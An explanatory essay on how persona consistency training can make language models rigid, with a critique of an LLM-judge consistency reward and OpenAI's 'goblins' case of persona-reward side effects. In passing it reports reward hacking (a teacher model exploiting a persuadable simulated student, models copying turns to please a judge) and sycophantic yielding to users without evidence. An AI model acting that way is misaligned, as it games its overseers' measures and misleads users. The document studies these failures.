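# Rigidity and lost responsiveness as side effects of persona consistency training

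## Persona consistency, drift and rigidity defined

In research on conversational AI, a persona is the character, role or set of traits that a language model shows in conversation. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, defined it as the character an artificial agent "plays or performs during conversational interactions", including background facts, use of language and manner of interacting. Developers usually write a description of the persona, called a profile here, which can be one line or several pages. Adherence is the degree to which replies match the profile.

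Persona drift is a model's move away from its profile without a good reason. Rigidity is a model's failure to change its behaviour when new evidence, a valid request or a changed situation justifies doing so. Research on persona consistency has mostly studied drift, although Li and his co-authors already called a persona "adaptive", because an agent may need to present different facets to different people.

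### Three kinds of profile

*Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into role-playing, where someone assigns the model a persona, and personalization, where the model adapts to its user's persona. For studying rigidity, it helps to divide role-playing further, because a model playing its own character is judged by different standards from one simulating a patient or a student. The profiles differ mainly in who or what may change them.

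The developer writes the profile of an assigned character, and the user may override only parts of it. *R²A* (2026), a method for training a persona into a model so that it no longer needs a persona prompt, uses an "accountable professional" with four commitments: ask for missing information, admit when a task is infeasible, point out a false premise, and hold a position when there is evidence for it. Each commitment comes with a condition. A rigid version of this professional would keep the behaviours but ignore the conditions, asking clarifying questions about requests that were already complete and defending an answer after the evidence no longer supported it.

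A simulated person has to be realistic. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, train models to play therapy patients, students and chat partners, partly so that other AI systems can practise on them. Without such training, a simulated depressed patient may turn cheerful after one exchange, and in earlier work a teaching model could easily talk a simulated student into a learning style that was easier to teach. Rigidity here would be a patient whom no therapy ever helps, or a student who never learns anything. *PHASE-Tree* (2026), a system for long role-play, uses prompt rules to set how much it takes to change a character. One highly significant event can change a character's occupation, while personality and speaking style need consistent evidence from at least 16 separate episodes. These thresholds are a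 sensible design choice, but they aren't a finding about people.

The last kind of profile records what a user likes and needs. The user is the authority on it, so the model should accept a plain statement such as "I've gone vegetarian", and a model that keeps suggesting steakhouses is rigid. Hints are harder to handle. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a "stability–adaptability tradeoff" in which a system that revises the stored profile too eagerly overwrites real preferences because of a passing remark, while one that revises it too cautiously misses real changes.

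### Telling drift from adaptation

A tutor's profile might say that it is witty and that it helps students do their own work. Helping students do their own work is a core commitment, which should survive ordinary requests to change it. Wit is a surface feature, which may vary with the situation, as may tone, wording and length. A student might write "stop joking, I have an exam tomorrow" and, some messages later, "just write my essay".

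| | The model changes | The model holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Change is warranted** ("stop joking, I have an exam tomorrow") | Proper adaptation: the tutor drops the jokes and goes straight to the exam topics | Rigidity: the tutor opens its next explanation with a pun |
| **Change is not warranted** ("just write my essay") | Drift: the tutor writes the essay. If it does so to please the student, this is also sycophancy | Proper steadiness: the tutor declines, and offers to work through an outline |

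Both messages are short, blunt instructions from the same student, and both ask the tutor to depart from its profile. They differ because the student is entitled to decide how the tutor talks but not whether it teaches. If the profile had described a general writing assistant, the essay request would have been valid and refusing it would have counted as rigidity.

A common way of measuring drift cannot distinguish it from proper adaptation. *SPASM* (2026), a system for generating simulated dialogues, puts questions such as "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" to a persona before and during a conversation, then computes how much the later answers differ in meaning from the first ones. Any difference raises the drift score, whether or not something in the conversation justified it. This may do little harm in a short chat, since motives rarely change in ten minutes, but in a long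 one it counts proper adaptation as drift.

Earlier work reviewed in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. One suggested cause is that the original instructions carry less weight as the conversation grows. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracked models' internal activations through synthetic conversations, found that models moved furthest from their default assistant character in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and only slightly in coding and writing. But *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark that tested 23 frontier models in long coding sessions, found substantial drift in some of them, mostly in their register and how they presented their identity. The two studies used different measures and different kinds of session, so their results need not conflict.

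Sycophancy is one cause of drift, but an AI tutor that loses its teaching manner over two hundred messages has also drifted, even if nobody pushed it to change. Researchers have also used the term "sycophancy" too broadly. Some call it "progressive sycophancy" when a model abandons a wrong answer because the user believes the right one, but *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) argues that this may be appropriate updating. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates the two cases by what the user supplies. In "unsupported-yielding", the model starts with a correct answer and gives it up under pushback that contains no new information. In "rational-updating", it starts with a wrong answer and corrects it after the user provides evidence.

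Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, add that whether a change was warranted depends on the support available when the model answered, not on whether the answer turned out to be right, since a user's hunch may happen to be right and a credible source may be wrong. This standard seems correct for the table too, except that "Stop joking" is not a factual claim, so the student is entitled to have it followed without giving any evidence.

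Their experiments give some reason to fear that moving a model out of the drift cell will put it in the rigidity cell. They gave models multiple-choice questions along with a claim about the answer, attributed either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy. In half the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the claim was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so it looks much less sycophantic. But it also adopted the trustworthy source's claim only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Some of that gap could reflect how firmly each model holds its initial answers, so the researchers also varied the instructions given to a single model. System prompts that warned only against deferring to the user also made models less likely to adopt the trustworthy source's claim, and the two drops correlated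 at 0.87 across the frontier models. These experiments used prompting on factual questions with no persona involved, so they bear on persona training only by analogy.

### How models learn to keep a profile

A developer can state the persona in the prompt without changing the model. Training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output.

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model part of an example conversation and a reply written by a person or another model, then adjusts the weights to make each word of that reply more probable. It minimizes the sum of −log p over the words of the reply, where p is the probability the model assigned to each word given everything before it. It never grades the model's own replies. If the tutor in the examples jokes at every turn, the model learns to do the same.

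Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a preference training method that uses pairs of replies to the same message, one marked better. It raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the reference point. A related method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), needs only single replies marked good or bad. The effect of either method depends on how the replies are marked. For example, if a user says "stop joking", marking a joking reply as better trains the model to be rigid, while marking a sober reply as better trains it to adapt.

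In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring rule gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for this, limits each update so that the model stays close to the version that wrote the replies. A consistency reward is higher when a reply agrees with the profile or with earlier replies.

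Human raters cost too much to score thousands of conversations, so developers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first. In the work by Abdulhai and colleagues, the judge receives a reply and a reference text, such as the profile, and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they are not. The average over all turns is the simplest of the paper's three consistency metrics and the one its training runs used as the reward. PPO treated each reply as a single action and the entire conversation so far as the situation in which the model chose it. Compared with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without this training, PPO raised the average score by 58.5% in open-ended chat, 37.6% in simulated counselling and 20.6% in tutoring, and it beat both supervised fine-tuning and KTO.

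The judge was also fairly reliable at deciding whether a reply fitted the profile. On excerpts from the counselling conversations, it agreed with human raters about 88% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another about 75% of the time. However, the raters were not asked whether departures from the profile were justified, so their agreement with the judge has no bearing on that.

### From speaker embeddings to consistency rewards

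Researchers first set out to fix self-contradiction. In answer to consecutive questions, a model trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation gave its home as Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England. Li and colleagues attributed this to such models favouring the most likely reply, which is in effect a consensus of everyone in the training data. They added a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for each of 74,003 Twitter users and used in generating every word. The gain was modest. Excluding ties, human judges found the persona model more consistent in 56.7% of comparisons. A second version combined the embeddings of speaker and listener, because people talk differently to different listeners, as Ross in the sitcom *Friends* does with his sister and his on-again, off-again girlfriend. It did no better than the simple version, probably because there was too little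 data.

*Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) described personas in plain sentences, which people can read and edit, unlike embeddings. The paper addressed three problems with chat models: they lacked a consistent personality, had no explicit long-term memory, and tended to give vague answers like "I don't know". Crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas of about five short sentences each, and pairs of workers then acted them out in 10,907 dialogues. The resulting dataset, Persona-Chat, became the standard material for this research. Some of its profile lines describe temporary states ("I am on a diet now"), but the dialogues required only six to eight turns from each person, so a character's circumstances had little time to change.

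Models trained on Persona-Chat still contradicted their profiles. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, detected these contradictions automatically using natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. They labelled about 310,000 pairs of sentences for training and used the classifier to lower the ranking of contradictory candidate replies. On profile lines about what the character has, such as pets, the share of top-ranked replies that were contradictions fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. The method did not change the dialogue model's weights. The classifier also compares only two sentences at a time, so it counts "I love going to basketball games" as contradicting "I don't like attending sporting events" even if the character explained, a sentence earlier, that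 her daughter has just joined a team.

Researchers then used the NLI signal in training. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) added a term to the supervised objective that lowers the probability of contradictory replies. The same technique also reduced repetition, which was already a problem before anyone rewarded consistency. On a persona chat task, ordinary supervised training produced replies in which 2.1% of phrases were repeats, compared with 0.04% in human replies.

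The earliest evidence of a side effect from training for persona consistency comes from *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). They used reinforcement learning with a reward that rose when a reply entailed a profile line and fell when it contradicted one. With this reward alone, the better of their two NLI classifiers cut contradictions from 12.1% to 7.2% of replies. But the replies became less fluent, and the number of distinct word pairs, a measure of variety, dropped from 823 to 517 on the paper's scale. Adding a second reward for sounding human reversed these losses. Variety rose to 1,275, and contradictions fell further, to 5.6%. The model was small by today's standards, and the experiment measured variety, not responsiveness to the user. Still, the comparison isolates the consistency reward as the cause,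 which few later studies do.

The methods of this period also differed in how they treated neutral replies, which neither follow from the profile nor conflict with it. In *Generate, Delete and Rewrite*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a system that drafts a reply and checks whether it follows from the profile. If it does not, the system masks about a tenth of the words and fills the gaps using the profile. The system therefore rewrites neutral replies in the same way as contradictory ones. In Persona-Chat's test conversations, however, an automatic classifier found that only 48% of the human replies followed from a profile line and about 1% contradicted one. The rest were greetings, questions and remarks about other things.

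## How a consistency reward penalizes justified change

The consistency rewards of 2020 used a small classifier to compare a reply with one profile sentence at a time. By 2025, an LLM judge could read a whole profile at once, and Abdulhai and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) used one to train simulated patients, students and chat partners. Their reward works well against the fault they designed it to fix, but it also lowers the score of a simulated patient who gets better for a good reason, as a ten-line dialogue can show.

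### The case for the reward

Chat models tend to be cheerful, partly because companies train them on human ratings to be helpful and harmless. This makes it harder for them to play someone depressed or disagreeable, and may cause the sudden recoveries in simulated therapy that Abdulhai and colleagues set out to prevent. A trainee who practised on such patients might conclude that a couple of kind sentences cure depression, and an AI counsellor trained on thousands of these conversations would learn the same lesson more thoroughly.

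The simulated student who lets a teacher talk him into an easier learning style causes a different problem, because a teacher model in training can exploit him to raise its score without teaching any better, which is known as reward hacking. A student who was harder to persuade would prevent this.

Others who build simulated patients describe the same fault. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) reports that, without constraints, such patients often lack consistency or fail to show realistic resistance. In *Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars* (2026), practising psychologists found the simulated patients realistic overall, but the patients were sometimes too cooperative.

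Some inconsistencies are more clearly failures. In one sample chat from Abdulhai and colleagues, a model played Ethan Thompson, who grew up in small-town Wisconsin and works as a sustainability coordinator at a brewery. When his chat partner asked what had brought him to the area, the model said he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue. Nothing in the conversation justified the change, and it's hard to object to a reward that discourages it.

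### Two models and a judge

One model plays a simulated person with a profile, such as "Alex, a 34-year-old IT technician with severe imposter syndrome", and another plays the therapist, teacher or chat partner. Researchers usually train the second model and treat the simulated person as a fixed part of the environment. Abdulhai and colleagues instead trained the patient and kept the therapist fixed.

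The researchers first had three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Mistral-7B-Instruct) write conversations of 10, 20, 40 and 60 lines, about 39,000 lines in all. The prompts reminded the models to stay in character, and the researchers regenerated a line when a model forgot its role altogether. The models still often contradicted their profiles, so the researchers argued for training instead of more careful prompting.

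The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the conversations with supervised learning, then trained it with PPO. During PPO, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, judged each line, and its score of 1 or 0 was the reward.

The model sees the whole conversation so far when it writes a line, but the judge sees only the profile and that line. If the therapist has just said something that would comfort almost anyone, the model can take account of it, but the judge can't. The same line therefore earns the same reward whatever came before it.

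### The three metrics

P is the profile, and r₁, r₂, …, r_T are the simulated person's T lines. J(x, y) is 1 if the judge finds y consistent with x, and 0 if not.

**Prompt-to-line consistency**, which served as the training reward, is the share of lines that fit the profile:

(1/T) × the sum of J(P, rₜ), for t = 1 to T

The judge has to describe the intention behind the line, then decide whether the line or the intention contradicts the profile.

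**Line-to-line consistency** leaves the profile out and compares each line with everything the same speaker said earlier:

(1/(T − 1)) × the sum of [the minimum of J(rᵢ, rₜ) over all i < t], for t = 2 to T

Because the score is a minimum, a line that conflicts with even one earlier line scores 0. In practice, the judge reads the conversation so far and lists any earlier lines by the same speaker that clearly conflict with the new one. This can catch a student who gives two different answers to the same question, but not an invented childhood in the Pacific Northwest that Ethan sticks to. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) criticizes such checks more broadly for verifying stable surface facts, such as a name or an occupation, but not the preferences that govern how a person reacts.

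**Q&A consistency** tests the model with a questionnaire:

(1/(T × K)) × the sum of J(aₖ, âₜₖ), for t = 1 to T and k = 1 to K

The judge writes K multiple-choice questions from the profile (five in these experiments), each with a correct answer aₖ. After every line, the model playing the person answers all of them, and âₜₖ is its answer to question k after line t. The answers can reveal a change of belief that no single line states outright. The researchers' example is a patient with social anxiety who starts to sound enthusiastic about large gatherings.

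The metrics all compare each line or answer with something earlier, either the profile or the person's previous lines, and later events can't change that reference point. This is right for a birthplace but wrong for a mood, and a patient's profile consists mostly of moods.

### A patient who gets better

Suppose a simulated patient, Nadia, has a profile that describes her as low and hopeless. She writes to her counsellor once a week for ten weeks and says in every message how she feels. Her first five messages are bleak. Then a new treatment starts to work, and from the sixth message on she is better and says so, which a counsellor would consider a success.

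A strict binary judge returns 0 whenever her stated mood differs from the reference. Five of her ten lines fit the profile, so her prompt-to-line score is 5/10, or 0.50. Line-to-line consistency is scored from line 2. Lines 2 to 5 agree with everything before them and earn 1 each, while lines 6 to 10 conflict with her bleak first message and earn 0, so she scores 4/9, or about 0.44. For Q&A consistency, if one of the five questions is about her mood and the others are about things that haven't changed, such as her job, the judge marks 5 of her 50 answers over the ten weeks wrong, and she scores 45/50, or 0.90.

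If she never improved, she would score 1.0 on all three.

| Nadia's course | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never improves | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Improves at line 6 and stays better | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Improves at line 6, reports feeling low again from line 7 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| "Cured" at line 2 for no reason | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.82 |

The last row shows the fault that the reward is meant to fix, and all three metrics penalize it most. But they do so because more of Nadia's lines conflict with her profile, not because the cure was implausible. If she had become cheerful at line 6 for no reason, she would have received the same scores as she did for recovering through treatment.

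The relapse row shows that the training reward encourages the model to write a relapse, even one without a cause. Once Nadia has reported feeling better, the model can recover most of its prompt-to-line score by making her miserable again at line 7, which raises the total from 0.50 to 0.90. Under a line-to-line reward, a relapse would leave the total at 4/9. After line 6 her history contains both bleak and hopeful messages, so any statement about her mood conflicts with one of them and scores 0. The model can score only by having her talk about something else. A model trained on this metric might therefore learn to have its patients change the subject, a different sort of unresponsiveness that might be harder to notice.

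The Q&A penalty is smaller only because four of Nadia's five questions had nothing to do with her mood. If all five had concerned her symptoms, the score would have dropped to 0.50, the same as prompt-to-line. This could happen with a patient whose profile describes little besides symptoms, because the questions come from the profile.

The penalty can also build up over a conversation. Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with some of the reward that follows it, so the admission at line 6 can lose the model more than one point. If a patient who says she feels better tends to go on saying so, the admission loses five points over the rest of the conversation, and the policy with the highest reward is never to make it. PPO limits how far each update can move the model, so training may not reach that policy, but nothing in the reward favors the admission.

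These calculations assume a strict judge, since no one has trained a model on Nadia. That assumption is probably too harsh for line-to-line consistency, where the judge reads the whole conversation and must find a "clear" conflict. It could find no contradiction when a patient explains her improvement. The published scores also suggest a more lenient judge. For Llama and Mistral, line-to-line consistency rose as conversations got longer, whereas under a strict judge a single change of mood would lower the score of every line after it. The researchers explain the rise by saying that inconsistent lines tend to agree with one another. But the formula also compares each line with the early ones from before the drift, so their explanation works only if the judge misses many of those conflicts. The assumption of a strict judge is easier to defend for the prompt-to-line metric, because the judge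 doesn't see the conversation and can't learn why anything changed.

The reward had no rule for accepting a change caused by something in the conversation, and no controlled way to revise Nadia's profile. Either would have treated her more fairly.

### How the judge scored real lines

The paper's appendix includes sample conversations with the judge's verdicts, and one is close to Nadia's case. Henry is a 47-year-old construction manager who has trouble expressing his emotions and hides his frustration behind humour. He fends off the therapist for four lines, and the judge marks each one consistent. The therapist keeps gently asking what he is afraid of finding out. On his fifth line, Henry answers that he is afraid of "getting exposed" and wonders whether people will find out that he isn't as put together as he pretends to be. The judge marks this line inconsistent because its vulnerability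 doesn't match his reluctance to express emotions, so Henry scores 4 out of 5.

A reluctant man who opens up a little after four patient questions has made roughly the kind of gradual progress a therapist hopes for, not a sudden recovery. The line also fits his profile, since someone who masks his feelings presumably has feelings to mask. If this had been a training run, the model would have received no reward for it.

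The judge did accept some changes. Over the course of a session, Casey, a student with social anxiety, comes to see that she may be looking to her partner for the validation her parents never gave her, and that this puts pressure on the relationship. The judge marked this insight as consistent because Casey kept hedging ("I think maybe") and still sounded unsure of herself. So a patient can learn something about herself without losing points as long as she still sounds symptomatic, but not if her symptoms ease.

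Other verdicts are mistakes. Alex, the technician with imposter syndrome, tells his therapist that he feels he's "on borrowed time" and that one wrong move will bring everything crashing down. The judge called this inconsistent, reasoning that Alex attributes his success to luck and doesn't fear catastrophic failure. But fear of being found out is central to imposter syndrome. His lines scored well only once he mentioned luck and praise, the words in his profile.

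When scoring students, the judge sometimes misapplied its instructions, which told it to answer YES if a line contradicted the profile. In two of the three sample lessons, it explained that a student's question fitted the student's learning style, then answered YES anyway. All four of the lines that counted against those students were errors of this kind. In the third lesson, the judge instead missed contradictions, giving a perfect score to a student who only discussed Napoleon's charisma, though his profile says he proposes real-world case studies. These few printed examples can't show how often the judge made errors, but they suggest that some of the "inconsistency" in the untrained models was noise.

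Judging lines in isolation also lets real errors through. After Ethan invented a career in search and rescue, the judge flagged that claim and the rescue story that followed it. But it passed his next line, which described how a mentor had brought him into the non-profit and, by itself, sounded plausible for an environmentally minded man from Wisconsin.

Other judges raise false alarms too. *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (2025) used a simulated customer and had Claude Sonnet 4 check 327 of its answers against the customer's profile. The judge flagged 20 conflicts, all of which the researchers found to be false when they checked by hand. Typically, it had treated a detail missing from the profile as a contradiction or assumed that a person of that type must enjoy a certain activity. The check used only prompting, so the false alarms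 didn't affect the simulated customer, but in a training run they would have been part of the reward.

Timing is particularly difficult for simulated patients. *PatientAct* (2026), a system for simulating therapy clients, improved on earlier simulators in several respects, including a half-point gain on a five-point scale for how well the client paced its disclosures. The LLM judge ranked the systems differently from the human evaluators and put an older simulator first on disclosure pacing. This matters for Henry, where the question is whether the fifth line was a believable moment to open up. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) treats disclosure timing as a gap in earlier simulators, which didn't let a patient's willingness to disclose grow with trust in the doctor.

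One could try to write the change into the profile. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students practise on simulated patients such as Katrina, who minimizes her suicidal thoughts, hesitates to accept help, and "opens up gradually with empathy". This profile describes a person better than Henry's does, and a judge given it would have some reason to accept a candid line. But the judge still couldn't tell from one line whether Katrina had opened up gradually or whether the therapist had shown any empathy, so she could confide everything in her first reply to a rude therapist and still pass.

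### What the training achieved

PPO's gains, which ran from 20.6% in tutoring to 58.5% in open-ended chat, are relative to the untrained model's score. The scores themselves, averaged over conversations of all four lengths, are these:

| Prompt-to-line score | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Tutoring (student) | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
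| Counselling (patient) | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

The gain looks largest in open-ended chat, but supervised fine-tuning produced almost all of it and PPO added only a thousandth of a point. PPO made more difference in tutoring and counselling, where supervised fine-tuning on existing conversations barely helped the student and made the patient worse than no training. KTO did worse still, scoring only 0.170 in 60-line counselling conversations. If the goal is a patient who stays ill for a whole session, there is good evidence for using PPO.

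More capable models might still have needed training to play the patient consistently. Without any consistency training, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B both scored above 0.94 as students and chat partners, but only 0.639 and 0.459 as patients. The sample was small, at 30 conversations. The researchers interpreted the low scores as a failure to remain consistent, which is probably right for the most part. Given what happened to Henry, though, some patients may have lost points for responding to their therapist.

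The size of the gains should be read with caution, because the same judge and metric produced both the reward and the final scores. A model that had learned the judge's quirks would score as well as one that had become better at playing a patient. The researchers also tested the trained models on 40 new conversations, but built them from ten existing personas. The untrained model's figures match those from their earlier survey, so they may not have compared it with the trained models on the same conversations.

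The text and the tables of the paper disagree in several places:

- The abstract claims that the method reduced inconsistency by over 55%. If inconsistency is 1 minus the score, the table implies a reduction of 72% in counselling and more than 94% in the other two tasks, so the claim is true but it isn't clear where the number comes from.
- The text describes consistency after PPO as stable or improving with length. That holds for students and, roughly, for chat partners, but for patients it slipped from 0.953 in 10-line conversations to 0.877 in 60-line ones. The untrained patient fell further, from 0.738 to 0.571.
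- The main text names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the model that the researchers trained, and the training appendix names Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an earlier release.
- On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of general instruction following, the text gives the trained model a win rate of 22.49%. In the table this is the figure after adjustment for length, and the plain win rate is 21.84%, against 22.92% for the base model.

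None of these changes the main result. The last matters least because a test of general instructions wouldn't show whether a patient responds to therapy anyway.

### Agreement with human raters

To check the judge, the researchers recruited thirty people online and asked them to rate lines from the conversations on a scale from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent). They counted ratings of 4 and above as consistent to compare them with the judge's binary verdicts. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other, so they also computed Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

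The discrepancies between the text and the tables are larger here. In the text, and on Abdulhai and colleagues' project page, the judge agreed with the raters 76.73% of the time (kappa 0.400), and the raters agreed with one another 69.16% of the time (kappa 0.063). The tables give 80.03% (kappa 0.552) for the judge and 72.91% (kappa 0.303) for the raters. In both versions, the judge agreed with the raters more than they agreed with one another. But a kappa of 0.063 would mean that the raters hardly agreed beyond chance on what counts as consistent, leaving little for a judge to match, while 0.303 would mean they agreed somewhat.

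The researchers chose prompt-to-line consistency as the reward partly because it "captures human intuition of consistency most reliably". Their table doesn't support this well. In open-ended chat, the judge matched the raters on 94% of line-to-line verdicts and 75% of prompt-to-line verdicts. For patients, the two metrics were close on raw agreement, at 90% and 88%, but kappa was 0.671 for line-to-line and 0.453 for prompt-to-line. Prompt-to-line had the higher kappa only in chat. It also took less compute, which may be the better reason for choosing it.

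For patients, agreement was 88% but kappa was only 0.453. This gap can arise when most lines obviously fit the profile, because a judge and a rater can then agree most of the time by calling everything consistent. Their disagreements fall mostly on the few lines that depart from the profile, which are the only lines where drift has to be told apart from warranted change.

Unlike the judge, raters saw the whole conversation up to the line they were scoring, so they knew what had led up to Henry's fifth line. But the scale covered only consistency, so a thoughtful rater could have given that line a 2 for departing from the profile while believing it was the best one in the conversation.

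### What the researchers conceded and didn't test

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that adherence to a predefined persona is a "narrow and static interpretation of identity" and that their approach "may in fact penalize justified shifts in tone or perspective". They add that people change their minds and adapt how they talk, and that the limitation is most apparent in counselling and open-ended conversation. They leave context-sensitive adaptation to future work. Henry's conversation suggests that "may" is too cautious for the scoring, because the judge did penalize a shift of this kind. The word is about right for the trained models, because nobody checked whether training made them less likely to shift when a shift was justified.

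The closest thing to a test of whether the reward made models rigid is a set of quality ratings that another LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave to ten conversations per task from the trained models. Adaptivity was 72% for chat partners, 75% for students and 40% for patients. We would expect this pattern if the reward had made patients rigid. But the researchers didn't rate the untrained model in the same way, so we can't tell whether training lowered the patients' score, and playing a depressed patient may in itself make a model look less adaptive. Patients also scored lower than the other two roles on most of the other qualities, including coherence, at 50%.

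Human ratings could have helped too, but the researchers give no separate figures for the 30 of 75 questions that used lines from the trained models. They write only that these ratings corroborate the gains. They also didn't test whether a therapist or teacher model learns more from practising with the trained simulators, although that was the main reason for building them. They trained only on prompt-to-line consistency, so it is unclear how a line-to-line or Q&A reward would behave in practice.

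The data contain no label for whether a change was warranted. The mental health task defines consistency as "the stability of the patient's narrative across the conversation", so a patient who responds to treatment counts as inconsistent. The tutoring task has less of this problem because a student's profile describes how she likes to learn, not what she knows. She can master the whole topic without contradicting her profile, and a preference for stories over lectures has little reason to change during one lesson. The reward therefore suits profiles whose contents should stay the same throughout the conversation.

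Researchers could test this directly with few resources. They could pair the same trained patient with a skilled therapist and with a useless one, repeat both sessions with the untrained model, and have clinicians rate how the patient responds without knowing which session they are rating. If training only removed the instant cures, the trained patient should still do better with the skilled therapist. If it produced rigidity, the patient should respond much the same way to both therapists.

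## How rewarding a persona's style produces repetition

If a judge approves of Alex, the technician with imposter syndrome, only when he mentions luck and praise, training pushes the model to mention them in every reply. Song and colleagues saw an early form of this in 2020, when their dialogue model's replies became less varied after they rewarded only persona consistency. The best-documented recent case comes from OpenAI, whose models developed a habit of talking about goblins.

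### How a marker comes to pay

A judge can't observe wit or warmth directly, so it relies on visible markers such as a joke, a catchphrase or a pet name. Suppose it accepts 95% of a witty tutor's replies that contain a joke but only 60% of those that don't, because any tutor could have written a plain explanation of fractions. (The numbers are invented.) If the tutor jokes in a share p of its replies, its average reward is

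0.60 + 0.35p

The expected reward is highest when p is 1, so the best policy is to joke every time. If the judge sees only the profile and one reply, it rewards an unwelcome joke as much as a welcome one, and the twentieth joke as much as the first.

Even a small reward advantage for joking can have a large effect on training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, has the model write several replies to the same message. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven replies score 0.90 and one with a joke scores 0.92, the joking reply gets a normalized score of about 2.6, the same as if it had scored 1.00. Other differences between the replies usually reduce the effect of a small advantage, but a judge that consistently gives slightly higher scores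 to replies with a particular marker can still change the model substantially.

The marker can be a whole conversational habit. *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for judging and training role-playing models, describes a character who ends every reply to a distressed user with a follow-up question. Each reply looks engaging on its own, so a judge that reads them one at a time rates them as excellent. But over the whole conversation, the character is following a template and ignoring how the user feels.

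Training can also reward copying. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that models trained against a small LLM judge repeated recent turns word for word, reaffirmed details for no reason and asked needless clarifying questions. The judge wasn't scoring persona consistency, but copying would also score well on a line-to-line consistency metric, since a repeated line rarely contradicts the original. The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but new tricks appeared. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, but it was too expensive to use as the training judge.

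### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how one of the company's persona rewards had unintended effects. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose was "Nerdy". Its system prompt described a playful, wise mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and enjoy the strangeness of the world. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI published don't mention any creatures.

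In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem alarming at the time. The account gives no absolute rates, so both words could still have been rare.

Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

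People who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games, so these figures don't show that training was responsible. OpenAI's next check is better evidence because it compared replies to the same task. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for those that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets. That figure counts every positive difference, however small, and an unbiased reward would have been higher for them in about half of the datasets.

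The habit also appeared in replies without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with it. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, but the absolute increases can still differ greatly. For example, if 10% of Nerdy replies and 0.1% of other replies mentioned goblins, doubling both rates would add 10 percentage points to the first and 0.1 to the second. However, most replies don't use the Nerdy prompt, so even a small rise among them affects many users.

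OpenAI thinks its own training data made the repetition worse. The reward favoured playful replies, some of which contained goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Some of the model's replies then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to include goblins as a normal part of an answer. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". Further searching found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

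The evidence for the audit's finding is stronger than the evidence that the goblins spread to ordinary replies. OpenAI doesn't describe a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have shown whether the spread depended on it. Two rates rose together, and the company says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

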